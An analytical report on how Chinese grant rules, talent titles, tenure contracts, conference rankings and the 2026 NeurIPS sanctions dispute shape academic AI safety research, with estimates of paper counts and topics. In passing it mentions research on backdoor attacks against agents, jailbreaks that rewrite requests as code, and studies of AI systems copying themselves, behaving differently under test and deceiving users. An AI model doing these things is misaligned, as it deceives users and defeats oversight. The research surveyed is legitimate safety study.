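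Applicants describe their proposed research and submit a CV with representative works, including the full text of their chosen papers. In 2026 the NSFC began asking applicants for a fuller account of their own contribution to each work, according to *2026年国家自然科学基金项目申请新政策新要求*, a briefing on Northwest A&F University's website. This could matter for applicants named in the middle of a safety benchmark's author list, which is often long because many people write and check the test items.

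The NSFC also now reviews class A applications from men under 35 and women under 38 separately, so these applicants no longer compete with researchers ten years older. It gave researchers who build scientific tools a separate track in classes A and B. The briefing lists no comparable track for AI safety.

The Ministry of Education awards the other well-known title, Changjiang Scholar. Under the ministry's 2018 rules, a distinguished professor in science or engineering could be no older than 45 and received a bonus of 200,000 yuan a year. A junior version, for scientists up to 38, brought 100,000 yuan a year. Researchers generally rank the junior title with class B and the distinguished professorship with class A.

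Since 2026, a researcher may hold only one national title at each level and apply for only one at that level in a given year. Someone with a class B grant, or another title of the same rank, cannot apply for class A until the final year of that grant or title.

The NSFC has a separate youth fund to bring scientists working abroad to China. Applicants to the 2025 round, described in The East is Read's *China adds science funding for young global talents*, had to hold a doctorate and have been born after 1 January 1985. They also normally needed 36 months of continuous work outside China after the doctorate. Successful candidates received between 1 and 3 million yuan over three years. The maximum is slightly more than the average project in the NSFC's governance and safety strand would have received, and recruits could spend their grants on any subject in science or engineering.

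Competition for these awards is so fierce that the NSFC is trying to restrain it. In its 2026 rules, the NSFC tells universities not to mobilise all their staff to apply, set compulsory targets, or reward and punish people over applications. Huanqiu's *推出7项改革!2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南出炉* (2026) reported that the NSFC also renewed its campaign against applicants and their friends who lobby reviewers. Funders rarely forbid practices that don't occur, so these warnings are reasonable evidence that universities press their staff hard to seek grants, though not that this pressure favours safety research.

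Safety researchers might have an advantage if reviewers saw their subject as new and nationally important, but reviewers could see robotics or AI for drug discovery the same way. Comparing applicants' success rates by topic would show whether safety researchers have an advantage.

### A benchmark or a monitoring system

To see how the rules combine, suppose a man born in mid-1993 began a six-year contract at a Chinese AI school in January 2024. It is now the end of 2026, his third year. He has a doctorate but no senior title, and his class C grant runs until the end of 2027. His promotion file is due in the spring of 2029, 27 months away, and he has enough students for one project at a time.

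He could spend those months on two safety benchmarks, one after the other, or work with a company on a system that monitors its chatbot for dangerous answers and alerts the staff. The person, the contract and the choice are hypothetical, but the grant rules are the NSFC's for 2026, and the example assumes they stay the same.

He has no senior title, so he can't lead a project under a call like the two that named alignment, and he can lead only one ordinary NSFC project at a time. The NSFC doesn't count grants that end in the year of application toward this limit, so he could apply for a general grant, its standard award for a topic of the applicant's choice, in March 2027, while his class C grant is still running.

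To compare the two projects, assume the following:

- Each benchmark takes nine months to build and write up.
- The monitoring system takes 18 months, including the time needed to get access to the company's data.
- Each finished paper can go to three A-class conferences over the next nine months.
- Each conference has a 25% chance of accepting it, whatever the others decided.
- There is an even chance that the company lets him publish.

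Two benchmarks give him up to six attempts at an A-class paper before his promotion file is due. Each attempt has a 75% chance of failing, so the chance that all six fail is 0.75⁶, or about 18%, which leaves an 82% chance of at least one success. The monitoring system gives him three attempts and a 58% chance of at least one success, but this falls to 29% because there is a 50% chance that the company forbids publication.

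These numbers are guesses, and conferences' decisions are not independent, because a weak paper tends to be rejected everywhere. At a lower acceptance rate of 13%, about the share of Chinese submissions that IJCAI accepted in 2026, the chances fall to 57% for the benchmarks and 17% for the system. The benchmarks have much better chances at either rate because they are quicker to build and nobody can stop him from publishing them.

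| Outcome | Two benchmarks | One monitoring system | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one A-class paper by spring 2029 | 82% | 29% | Calculated from the assumptions |
| Record for the March 2028 grant round | One finished benchmark, perhaps accepted | An unfinished system | NSFC application dates and the assumed schedule |
| Company money | None | A company contract | Assumption |
| Leading a special safety project before promotion | Not eligible | Not eligible | NSFC rule in both alignment calls |
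| Prospects for class B | Better if a paper is accepted | Worse unless reviewers give weight to the system itself | Inference from the use of representative works |

The March 2028 round matters for titles too. If the NSFC moves its birth-date limit forward each year, that round will be his last chance to apply for class A in the separate review for men under 35. Missing it would matter little to him, since few people would win class A on one benchmark paper. But a stronger candidate of the same age could miss a realistic chance at class A if a project finished three months too late.

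Promotion to associate professor would give him a senior title and let him lead projects under grant calls like the two that named alignment. In this example, he has to meet the usual publication requirements for promotion before he can compete for safety funding.

Other rules favour the monitoring system. The NSFC and companies jointly pay for basic research on problems that industry needs to solve. *2026年度国家自然科学基金企业创新发展联合基金项目指南（第二批）* (2026) lists grants that average about 2.6 million or 10 million yuan over four years. The guide begins with petrochemicals. Our assistant professor would need a company to sponsor a topic on chatbots. Companies also fund research through learned societies, but the amounts can be modest. NYU Shanghai's *2026 CAAI-Ant Group Research Fund (AGI Special Program)* (2026) describes a fund from Ant Group and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence that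 offers 300,000 yuan a project.

His school could change the comparison more than any grant could. It could class his work as applied and accept a system in daily use as a representative work. The monitoring system would then help his promotion at least as much as the benchmarks if it had at least an 82% chance of going into use, even if the company forbade any paper. Counting company contracts as well would lower that threshold. Before he started, he could also negotiate the right to publish, which would double the chance of a paper from 29% to 58%.

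The example somewhat supports the claim that academic rewards favour publishable methods, at least for someone on a short contract at a school that mainly values papers. It barely supports the claim that these rewards draw academics to safety, because every figure in the calculation would be the same if he instead built two image-generation benchmarks with the same schedule and chance of acceptance.

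## How many safety papers Chinese universities publish, and of what kind

By mid-2026 Chinese researchers were releasing 50 to 60 papers a month on the safety of advanced AI, up from about six a month in 2023, according to Concordia AI's research database. *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the American AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, reported the later figure after the show's host, Nathan Labenz, visited China in July 2026. Academic rewards for safety research could explain this growth, but so could a general boom in chatbot research.

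### What Concordia AI counts

The database contains published papers and preprints, which researchers post online before a conference or journal accepts them. For its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI included only papers on frontier AI to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. Frontier AI mostly meant large general-purpose models, but also included AI models for scientific research, which someone might misuse to design a pathogen or a poison.

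| Approximate period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| April to November 2023 | 6 | 13, on an easier test |
| November 2023 to May 2024 | Nearly 15 | 11 |
| Mid-2026 | 50–60 | 28 |

Chinese researchers released about 130 papers in the 13 months of the first two periods. At the 2026 rate, they release that many in under three months.

Output grew fastest at the start. It increased by a factor of 2.5 between the first two periods, equivalent to doubling about every five months. From early 2024 to mid-2026 it doubled about every 15 months. The Cognitive Revolution describes the whole rise as more than tenfold, from "a couple" of papers a month in 2023, but Concordia AI's own average for most of that year was six a month, which implies an eight- to tenfold rise.

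Concordia AI left out research on smaller models to keep its dataset clearly defined. The omission probably makes safety research appear to have grown faster than it did. A professor who had moved from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots would look like a newcomer to safety, because the dataset would contain only the chatbot papers.

Preprints are relevant to the claim about topics because they show what researchers chose to work on. But many never appear at a conference that a promotion committee would recognise, so a preprint isn't evidence that anyone rewarded the researchers for the work.

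Concordia AI also has an interest in the field's success. Two of its staff contributed to a paper on AI deception led by Peking University, according to its newsletter, AI Safety in China. However, Concordia AI publishes the database online, so others can check which papers it included.

Different definitions would produce very different totals. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) summarises the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which tracks "responsible AI", a term that usually also covers fairness and privacy. A paper on racial bias in a small face-recognition model could count as responsible AI but would not meet Concordia AI's rule. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, uses software to find safety papers in a large body of research on all kinds of AI, including older and smaller systems. A country that does a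 lot of work on fairness, or on the reliability of small models, would rank higher on these broader measures than on Concordia AI's.

### Who writes the papers

The monthly totals include papers from companies and state laboratories as well as universities. Universities had 20 of the 28 key groups in 2026. If they also wrote that share of the papers, they would have produced about 36 to 43 a month. This estimate is rough, because key groups publish more than others and may not be typical.

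The largest known contributor is Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute rather than a university, which also builds its own models. It accounts for roughly one in ten papers in the database, according to ChinaTalk. Some of these have university co-authors. PACEbench, a test of whether AI models can carry out realistic cyberattacks, came from researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so a count of university papers could reasonably include or exclude it.

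In spring 2024 at least seven of the 11 key groups were at universities, so the universities' share has changed little since. Most of the groups were in Beijing and Shanghai. The number of key groups fell from 13 the previous October, even though output was rising, because Concordia AI raised its standard for a key group to three frontier safety papers in a year by the same senior author. It dropped five groups, merged two at Tsinghua that had the same leader, and added four.

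Some of the five groups that dropped off the list in about seven months may have tried safety research briefly and moved on, or they may have published one safety paper a year throughout, which was too few to stay on the list. The rise to 28 groups by 2026 may also be partly due to the whole field publishing more, which would bring more groups up to three papers a year.

Eight of the eleven groups had a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or who was among the most-cited 2% of scientists in their field. Concordia AI took these honours as a sign that the groups' future work would be good. The honours also suggest that the people directing safety research in 2024 already had much of what the career rules reward, and were not mainly assistant professors trying to keep their jobs.

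However, Concordia AI counts only senior authors when it identifies key groups, so it would find established professors regardless of why they took up the subject. First authors are more often students or junior researchers, so studying their careers would better test whether deadlines and degree requirements affect the choice of topic.

### Which topics are common and which are scarce

Alignment was the most common topic in Concordia AI's 2024 dataset of safety papers, ahead of attacks and defences, even though leading security conferences welcome papers about attackers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the least common of the main topics.

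| Type of work | Position in spring 2024 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Most common | Making a model forget harmful material |
| Robustness and attacks | Strong | Planting hidden triggers in AI agents |
| Benchmarks and evaluation | Growing interest in severe risks | Testing for help with cyberattacks |
| Misuse and wider risks | Present in several forms | Marking text so that others can tell AI wrote it |
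| Interpretability | Much rarer than the others | Reading a model's beliefs from its internal signals |

Concordia AI defines alignment broadly, as controlling how AI systems tend to behave and making their actions benefit society. Much of the work in this category improves how developers train models. Peking University's Yang Yaodong wrote about weak-to-strong correction, in which a weaker model improves a stronger one's answers. Researchers at Fudan University and ByteDance studied unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. Only a few papers made early attempts at scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise systems too capable for them to check directly.

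The prediction based on security venues may therefore hold for the narrower problem of models that acquire unwanted goals, but it fails for alignment as a whole. Research on training methods suits the large machine-learning and language conferences, which are also highly ranked. Such methods also weaken the claim that academic rewards favour work companies can't use, because a company that trains chatbots can use a better way to make them refuse dangerous requests. ByteDance researchers were writing on unlearning at the same time as Fudan's.

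Research on attacks often applies a familiar method to a new target. A Tsinghua group and the company RealAI tested whether altered images could mislead two American chatbots, Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Peking University and WeChat AI researchers successfully used backdoors, hidden triggers that make a system misbehave when a particular input appears, to attack agents that shop online or use software tools. Shanghai AI Lab rewrote ordinary requests as computer code to see whether models' safety training still worked.

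Research on one kind of attack can also lead to several papers. In November 2025 a Chinese group reported ways to cause failures in vision-language-action models, which control robots by combining images with instructions. In April 2026 the same group published a defence that first trains a model to withstand corrupted inputs and then teaches it the robot's task. The two papers fit the incentives well, because each has a clear result and the first creates the need for the second. They are also sound engineering, since an engineer has to find a weakness before fixing it. American groups publish in much the same pattern, as Labenz points out, so it is not good evidence of a peculiarly Chinese incentive.

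Chinese safety research has produced many benchmarks. By the end of 2024, Concordia AI's database listed more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, according to AI Safety in China. At least three government-backed institutes had also published tests for frontier AI. SALAD-Bench, from Shanghai AI Lab, has more than 200 questions on severe harms such as biological weapons, malicious software and psychological manipulation. FLAMES tests for ordinary harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony.

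CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, compared Chinese and foreign benchmarks in a November 2025 report. Their methods were similar, but foreign tests concentrated more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrated on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. This suggests that regulation also creates demand for safety work. A professor who builds a test of political content may be responding to regulators as much as to a promotion committee, and companies have to satisfy those regulators too.

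Research on misuse covers chemistry, cyberattacks and deception with generated images and text. Biology appears less often among the examples, though Chinese researchers had published work on safer protein models by late 2025, according to AI Safety in China. Labenz also saw a talk in July 2026 about dividing a model into parts so that its developers could switch off the dangerous ones. If that method works outside the laboratory, it would directly help companies that release their models for anyone to download.

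Interpretability papers are scarce in Concordia AI's database partly because its counting rule excludes work on small models, which much interpretability research uses because they are easier to analyze. Chinese researchers may therefore do more interpretability work than the database shows. Career pressure could also discourage this research, since trying to understand a model may not produce a clear result, but the 2024 figures don't distinguish that effect from the effect of the counting rule.

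More recent papers cover risks that once seemed remote, such as AI systems copying themselves without permission, behaving differently when they detect a test, and deceiving users. Labenz also found two 2026 papers on interpretability and thought the subject was growing. He chose his examples to show how closely Chinese research resembles Western research, so they show that researchers in China study these topics, but not how commonly.

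At the July 2026 launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua, Chinese researchers said that earlier work by several Western safety organisations had inspired theirs. An established Western literature can attract academics to a topic because it gives them methods to improve on and results to beat. But researchers also follow good ideas when there is no reward for doing so, and they would choose much the same topics in either case.

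### Whether conferences favour safety

Conferences have made it easier for safety researchers to find suitable reviewers. AAAI, the general AI conference, had a separate track for alignment in 2026, and the main language-processing and machine-learning conferences also list safety or alignment as a subject area. An author who once had to present a jailbreak as a problem in optimisation or linguistics can now submit it as a safety paper.

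A separate conference track for safety papers shows that organisers expect enough papers to fill it. It doesn't show that safety papers are more likely to be accepted, because a popular new track can attract weak submissions as easily as strong ones. A better test would be to compare the acceptance rate for safety papers with the rate for other papers of similar quality at the same conference.

Even a real advantage might have only a modest effect on a career. If an alignment track raised the chance of acceptance at each attempt from 25% to 30%, the chance that the assistant professor in the earlier example would get an A-class paper from his two benchmarks would rise from 82% to 88%. With only three attempts, it would rise from 58% to 66%. A difference of this size could settle a choice between two projects that interested him equally, but it would hardly persuade an expert in image generation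 to start again in a new field.

### Whether safety has grown faster than other research

If rewards drew Chinese academics to safety in particular, safety's share of their AI research would grow. The number of safety papers increased by a factor of 3.3 to 4 from early 2024 to mid-2026, so safety's share rose only if the total number of Chinese papers on large models grew more slowly. Concordia AI's 2024 report did not count all large-model papers, so its series cannot show whether that happened.

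Safety's share of Chinese large-model papers could have risen or fallen, depending on the missing figure for growth in the total. Suppose the share was 3% in early 2024. If the total then tripled, the share would have risen to between 3.3% and 4% by mid-2026. If the total grew fivefold, the share would have fallen to between 2% and 2.4%, even though researchers were writing more than three times as many safety papers. Fivefold growth is quite possible, because scientists in many other fields were adopting large models over the same period.

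Safety was a small part of Chinese AI research in 2024. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* reports that 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers that year. That makes over 7,800 in total, counting joint papers once for each institution. At the spring 2024 rate of 15 a month, there would be 180 safety papers in a year, about 2% of that total. The true share was probably lower, because many of the institutions must have published far more than 50 papers, although double-counting joint papers has the opposite effect on the estimate.

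Safety research was also concentrated in few institutions. There were only 28 key groups in 2026, so at least 128 of those 156 institutions (82%) had none. The CCF list, state grants and talent titles affect researchers across the country, so if they strongly favoured safety, one might expect more universities to have built up a group by now. However, researchers at less wealthy universities may lack the computing budget or the contacts, and some may publish one or two safety papers a year without reaching the threshold.

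Comparing China with other countries gives a rough test of whether safety makes up an unusually high share of its AI research. Times Higher Education and Digital Watch's *Report shows China outpacing the US and EU in AI research* both describe a study by Daniel Hook, head of the research-data company Digital Science, which found that in 2024 China published at least as much AI research as the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined. If safety made up the same share of AI research everywhere, China would also publish at least as many safety papers as those places combined.

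The Western figure for safety is much less reliable. Labenz asked AI chatbots, whose estimates ranged from 50 to a few hundred papers a month for the United States or the English-speaking countries. The table below uses the middle of the Chinese range, 55 papers a month. If China and the West publish equal amounts of AI research overall, as assumed here, a result of 1 means that safety makes up the same share of AI research in both.

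| Western safety papers a month (assumed) | Safety's share in China compared with the West |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 0.18 |

Only the lowest estimate puts China ahead, and only slightly. Adding safety papers from the European Union, which the chatbots' estimates mostly leave out, would probably reduce all three results. But the chatbots did not apply Concordia AI's rule, and a looser definition of safety would have inflated the Western number and made China's output look smaller by comparison.

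The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Chinese universities, because independent non-profit organisations and companies write many of the West's safety papers. Suppose universities wrote 40 of China's 55 papers but only 50 of 100 Western ones. The ratio for universities alone would then be 0.8, instead of the 0.55 in the table. Chinese universities would still be behind, but the gap would be well within the error of these estimates.

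Safety therefore probably makes up no larger a share of AI research in China than in the West, and quite possibly a smaller one. This is weak evidence against the idea that safety especially attracts Chinese professors, because they compare it with the other topics open to them in China, not with what American professors study. Safety could be rarer in China than in the United States and still be the fastest-growing topic at Chinese universities. To find out whether it is, someone would have to count all Chinese papers on large models for each year, using the same rule Concordia AI uses to count safety papers.

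## What happens when the rewards change

Publication counts can't show why researchers chose a topic. Changes in the rewards provide better evidence, because researchers' work can be compared before and after. But a reward can increase the number of papers without affecting what they are about. Suppose a school publishes 100 AI papers a year, five of them on safety, and a new bonus raises output by a fifth in every subject. The school now publishes six safety papers, but safety still makes up 5% of the total and nobody has switched topics. To show that academic rewards draw researchers to safety, a study would have to measure switching, and nearly all the available studies measure only output.

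### Cash, promotion and submissions to *Science*

*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) provides the broadest comparison. It uses the journal *Science*'s records of 110,870 research articles submitted from 2000 to 2009 to compare 30 countries, 11 of which introduced a national policy during that decade to reward publication in international journals. The statistical model included a separate baseline for each country and adjusted for university research spending and for changes that affected every country in the same year. After introducing a reward of any kind, countries submitted about 22% more papers to *Science* than the model would otherwise predict.

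The results differed by type of reward:

| Reward | Countries that introduced it | Submissions | Published papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for each paper | China, South Korea, Turkey | +46% | −2%, not significant |
| Better pay or promotion | Germany, Spain | +12% | +34% |
| More money for the university | Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Norway | +24% | +21%, not significant |

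China is in the cash group because institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences began paying for papers in 2001. Bonuses could reach half a scientist's salary or more. On these figures, cash led scientists to send far more papers to *Science* without getting more of them published. The estimate for published papers is very imprecise, though, and is compatible with anything from a fall of about 46% to a rise of about 78%. It is therefore too weak to support the conclusion of The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011), a post on a publishing blog, that bonuses have no effect on success.

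The larger problem is that the result for cash depends on three countries. China accounts for nine of the 15 yearly observations under a cash policy, going by the dates Franzoni and colleagues give for each policy. Chinese science was growing quickly in those years for many reasons, and research spending captures only some of them. The researchers say they can't test for causality and that other reforms may have come in at the same time. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen suggested that general pressure on scientists produces both the bonuses and the extra submissions.

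The German and Spanish result is more relevant to a Chinese assistant professor today, who has more to gain from promotion than from a bonus. It is also the only one with a clear rise in published papers. But it rests on two European countries, and the rise in submissions disappeared when Franzoni and colleagues replaced research spending with each country's total number of publications. They didn't examine topics, and they had no data on individual scientists, so they couldn't tell whether the same people were submitting more often or new people had started to submit.

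In 2026 the organisers of IJCAI, an AI conference, used a charge instead of a reward. They let authors submit a paper free if none of them had another paper under review there. An author with several papers had to pay $100 for each one after the first. Leiphone reported that the share of papers whose authors had submitted nothing else rose to 40%, from 25% in earlier years. No corresponding author had more than four papers accepted, whereas leading authors often had eight or more in the past.

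These figures cover all countries and lack a comparison with a similar conference that charged no fee. Some of the change may also be only in who is listed as an author, because a professor could make a student's submission free by leaving his own name off it. Even so, $100 is small next to the cost of attending a conference abroad, and within a year the fee seems to have changed how computer scientists submit papers. This makes it more plausible that they would respond to something as valuable as promotion.

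### Contracts with a deadline

Researchers on up-or-out contracts work to a deadline until they are promoted. If the deadline makes them cautious, their work should become more adventurous after promotion. Giorgio Tripodi, Benjamin Jones, Dashun Wang and their co-authors compared the work of more than 12,000 professors before and after tenure. They found that tenured researchers may publish less but often have more novel ideas, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025).

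This fits the idea that deadlines discourage risk. However, a newly tenured professor is also older and more experienced, and may run a larger group, so the end of the deadline may not be the only cause. The professors were also American, and American universities do not use the CCF list.

The evidence from China is more limited. Surveys of university staff suggest that shared leadership encourages people to try new ideas, but less so under strict up-or-out contracts. They also suggest that being on the tenure track makes no significant difference by itself. However, the surveys rely on people's descriptions of their own behaviour, and universities with strict contracts may differ from others in many ways.

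Novelty is also separate from choice of topic. A benchmark that tests chatbots for one more kind of harmful answer is a low-risk project in a new field, while a theory of image compression could be highly original work in an old one. A deadline could therefore encourage some kinds of safety research and discourage others. This is more relevant to the claim that rewards favour publishable methods than to the claim that they draw people to safety.

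Tongji University in Shanghai may soon provide better evidence. In August 2026 it announced that it would abolish tenure. It proposed to review academics without tenure every three years and those with tenure every six, as reported in Times Higher Education's *‘An earthquake in Chinese academia’*. One academic warned that this could "encourage short-term publishing strategies". Tongji had not yet said what the reviews would assess, and they might concentrate on teaching. If they concentrate on research, comparing Tongji's established professors with those at similar universities that kept tenure could show whether Tongji's moved to quicker projects or different subjects.

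### Output after the 2020 reform

The 2020 reform told universities to stop relying on counts of papers in indexed journals. If researchers write papers because universities reward them, this should have led to fewer papers. *China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) found no immediate change. In 2020, Chinese researchers published a record 590,649 papers indexed by Web of Science.

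The record is weak evidence of how researchers respond to rewards. The ministries issued their instructions in February 2020, and authors must have finished many of that year's papers before then. The pandemic also led to a surge in medical research. Shu and colleagues compared Chinese output with its own past and had no comparison group of researchers unaffected by the reform. Their figure also comes from an index of journals, so it is a poor guide to computing.

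The rewards may hardly have changed, which is a more basic problem. All 31 provincial-level governments responded to the ministries within a year, but 15 simply forwarded the instructions. The other 16 issued their own documents, but none offered another way to assess research. Shu and colleagues also describe universities that replaced cash for each paper with points that staff could convert into pay at the end of the year. The source they cite dates from 2017, so some universities may have been using points before the ban. Either way, if the rewards stayed much the same, we would expect steady output even from researchers who respond strongly to them.

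They also predicted how the new policy's limits on money for publication fees would affect open-access publishing. Chinese institutions were responsible for 89,165 papers in open-access journals in 2018, and between 58,769 and 83,961 of these would not have qualified for the money. Without them, there would have been 14% to 20% fewer open-access papers worldwide. This is an upper limit on the predicted loss, because the calculation assumes that no author would find other money or choose another journal.

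Rewards changed in the opposite direction in the 1990s, when Nanjing University became the first in China to assess researchers by their indexed papers. It then rose to the top of the national rankings, and other universities copied the rule. This suggests that universities respond to rankings, though it doesn't show how much of Nanjing's rise came from the rule.

The origin of the 2020 reform also bears on whether rewards favour papers over practical use. Early in the pandemic, Chinese scientists published evidence of human-to-human transmission in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Local health workers learned of it from the paper, according to Shu and colleagues, and the public accused the scientists of delaying the response. The episode doesn't prove that career rewards were to blame, since scientists may have good reasons to send urgent findings to a famous journal. But the ministries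 evidently thought the rewards were part of the problem, since they changed the assessment rules within weeks.

### The NeurIPS dispute, day by day

In March 2026 several Chinese scientific bodies abruptly reduced the rewards for publishing at NeurIPS after a dispute over US sanctions. The dispute began on 23 March, when the Californian foundation that runs the conference released a handbook for authors. The foundation said it could not provide services such as peer review to people representing organisations under US sanctions, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). NeurIPS had applied similar limits in earlier years, but usually case by case and only after accepting a paper, according to *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

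The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers more sanctions than NeurIPS had to apply, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The rule therefore seemed to exclude companies such as Huawei and SenseTime, and anyone who wrote papers with them. A university group could have been excluded because of one co-author at one of these companies.

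On 25 March CCF urged Chinese computer scientists not to review for NeurIPS or submit papers to it, and threatened to remove the conference from the CCF list unless NeurIPS corrected its mistake. The next day the Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott and said it would take NeurIPS off its own list, without setting a condition, HK01 reported. The China Society of Image and Graphics objected as well, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*.

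On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a national federation of scientists, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It also barred applicants for its own projects from using that year's NeurIPS papers as representative works. CAST's *Statement* (2026) allowed an exception for papers that the relevant national society had assessed and vouched for.

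NeurIPS apologised the same day. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it welcomed papers from all institutions that complied with the law. It also replaced the link with one to a narrower list, ending the broad rule after four days.

CAST didn't fully restore recognition. On 31 March it said that NeurIPS papers from 2025 and earlier still counted automatically. Researchers with 2026 papers would have to ask a national society to assess them, and CAST would accept the society's verdict. CAST would decide later about papers from 2027 onwards, 聯合新聞網 reported. Other institutions could make their own rules, so a university could still count a NeurIPS 2026 paper towards promotion. In mid-April, CAST was still refusing automatic recognition. CCF had threatened to drop NeurIPS unless the conference changed course, which it had done by then.

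### What the dispute did to submissions and careers

The rules changed about six weeks before the paper deadline. One researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that he was struggling to decide whether to submit, partly because his collaborators at other institutions and companies had different priorities. Another, who had helped run the review process in earlier years, said many of his peers had decided not to submit. They feared that people in China would consider submitting "politically incorrect" and that this would harm their careers.

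This is direct testimony that career worries affected where people planned to publish, but it comes from two anonymous researchers, and the second was describing other people's motives. The fear also went beyond losing credit for a paper. CAST controlled recognition only for its own projects, and on 31 March it promised to respect authors' choices and not to link submissions to politics. If the second researcher was right, the promise left many of his colleagues worried. They may have worried less about CAST's rule than about how a future promotion committee would see them.

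No public count appears to show whether Chinese submissions fell. A large fall should be visible if NeurIPS publishes figures by country, because Chinese researchers presented more papers there in 2025 than Americans did, and Tsinghua was the largest contributor. The conference received more than 21,500 submissions in total that year. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 proposals for its 2026 workshops, which are smaller meetings held alongside the main conference. That was significantly more than the year before, but NeurIPS gave no breakdown by country, so a boycott by Chinese authors could easily go unnoticed in the total.

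At least one prominent Chinese researcher accepted an invitation to speak at NeurIPS 2026. Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, was to give a talk in Sydney on 8 December. He would be the first invited speaker at the main venue from a mainland university or research institute, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). But a senior scientist giving an invited talk does not need another representative work, so his decision is weak evidence of what an assistant professor would do.

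Even a large fall would be hard to interpret. Some authors might have stayed away on principle, just as Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review for NeurIPS even though the rule did not affect her institution. Others might have lost their travel funding. Isolating the effect of recognition would require comparing researchers who planned to apply to CAST with similar researchers who did not.

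Results from another conference, ICLR 2026, suggest that researchers will submit in large numbers without CCF's approval. Authors submitted their papers before CCF added ICLR to its list in March 2026, yet mainland Chinese institutions accounted for 43.7% of the 5,356 accepted papers, compared with 31.9% for American ones, according to 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變*. Tsinghua had 332. But Tsinghua had put ICLR in its own class A years before, and four large technology companies produced 447 of the papers, so many authors either had recognition from their own university or didn't need any.

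The NeurIPS dispute is therefore moderate evidence that recognition of a venue matters to academic careers, but it is no evidence that recognition moves people into safety research. A group that had written a paper on jailbreaks and decided to avoid NeurIPS in May could send it to AAAI in July without changing the subject.

The dispute could still affect research topics in the long run. One of the scientists told The Wire China that national bodies, including CAST, had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how the conferences could become more competitive. If those conferences gained prestige, their reviewers would have more influence over which safety questions Chinese academics study. It is too early to know whether the reviewers would favour research on content control, dangerous capabilities or something else.

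### Whether rewards move people between topics

No published study appears to have measured whether Chinese grant calls or talent titles move researchers from one subject to another. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) used a method that could help. They studied the China Initiative, an American government campaign begun in 2018 that made research collaboration with China harder. They compared Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans with those who had worked with Europeans, and estimated that the campaign cut the first group's citations by 6% a year. This comparison removes changes common to both groups, though researchers with American partners may have differed in other ways that affected their later work. The estimate doesn't show how researchers respond to grant calls or talent titles, because the campaign disrupted collaboration and did not change what Chinese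 universities reward.

The NSFC's two calls that named alignment would allow a similar comparison, because only researchers with a senior title could lead a project. Suppose that between 2023 and 2025 safety's share of associate professors' papers rose from 2% to 5%, while its share of assistant professors' papers rose from 2% to 4%. General enthusiasm for safety could explain a rise of two percentage points in both groups, and the calls might explain the associate professors' additional point.

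This comparison could be biased in either direction. Assistant professors could join a senior colleague's project, which would make the calls look less effective than they were. Associate professors usually have more students and can take up a fashionable subject faster, which would make the calls look more effective than they were. The calls were also so small that their effect might be undetectable among thousands of professors, even if every member of the winning teams was new to the subject.

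Talent titles need a different test because they aren't tied to a topic. A study could compare researchers who narrowly won a class B grant with those who narrowly missed one. If the winners moved into safety more often, the money or security that comes with a title might have helped them switch. But this comparison would only cover what researchers do after winning, and the claim about topics also concerns what they study in order to win. Testing that would require following all the applicants, using the NSFC's records of unsuccessful proposals, because many more researchers adjust their plans to suit a grant than ever receive it.

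## What researchers say, and when their groups turned to safety

Chinese academics have said a lot about the pressure to publish, in interviews and surveys that cover many subjects. There is much less evidence about why safety researchers chose their topic, and most of it comes from a few eminent scientists who have little left to gain from promotion.

### Pressure to publish

Zhang and Wang published interviews in 2024 with 30 faculty members and five students at three elite universities, according to *Researchers from Elite Institutions in China Admit Committing Research Misconduct*, a blog post by Enago, a company that sells editing services to researchers. Some interviewees admitted unethical practices, which they said they had used to keep their posts under the Double First-Class Initiative, a state programme to raise selected universities to world standard. One faculty head told staff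 who missed their publication targets to "leave as soon as possible", according to Semafor's *Chinese scientists admit to faking research over institutional pressure* (2024). People rarely confess to misconduct without cause, so the pressure on these interviewees was probably real. But people who have cheated have a reason to blame the system, and 35 interviews can't show how common such pressure is.

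Scientific American's *Low Quality Studies Belie Hype about Research Boom in China* drew on interviews with 19 young researchers and concluded that tenure at a top university required at least six papers in SCI-indexed journals and a national grant in the researcher's own name, all within about five years. A scholar at Huaqiao University said she had failed an assessment and might lose her job despite writing a 200,000-word book, according to Times Higher Education's *'Up-or-out' culture heaps pressure on China's junior academics* (2024).

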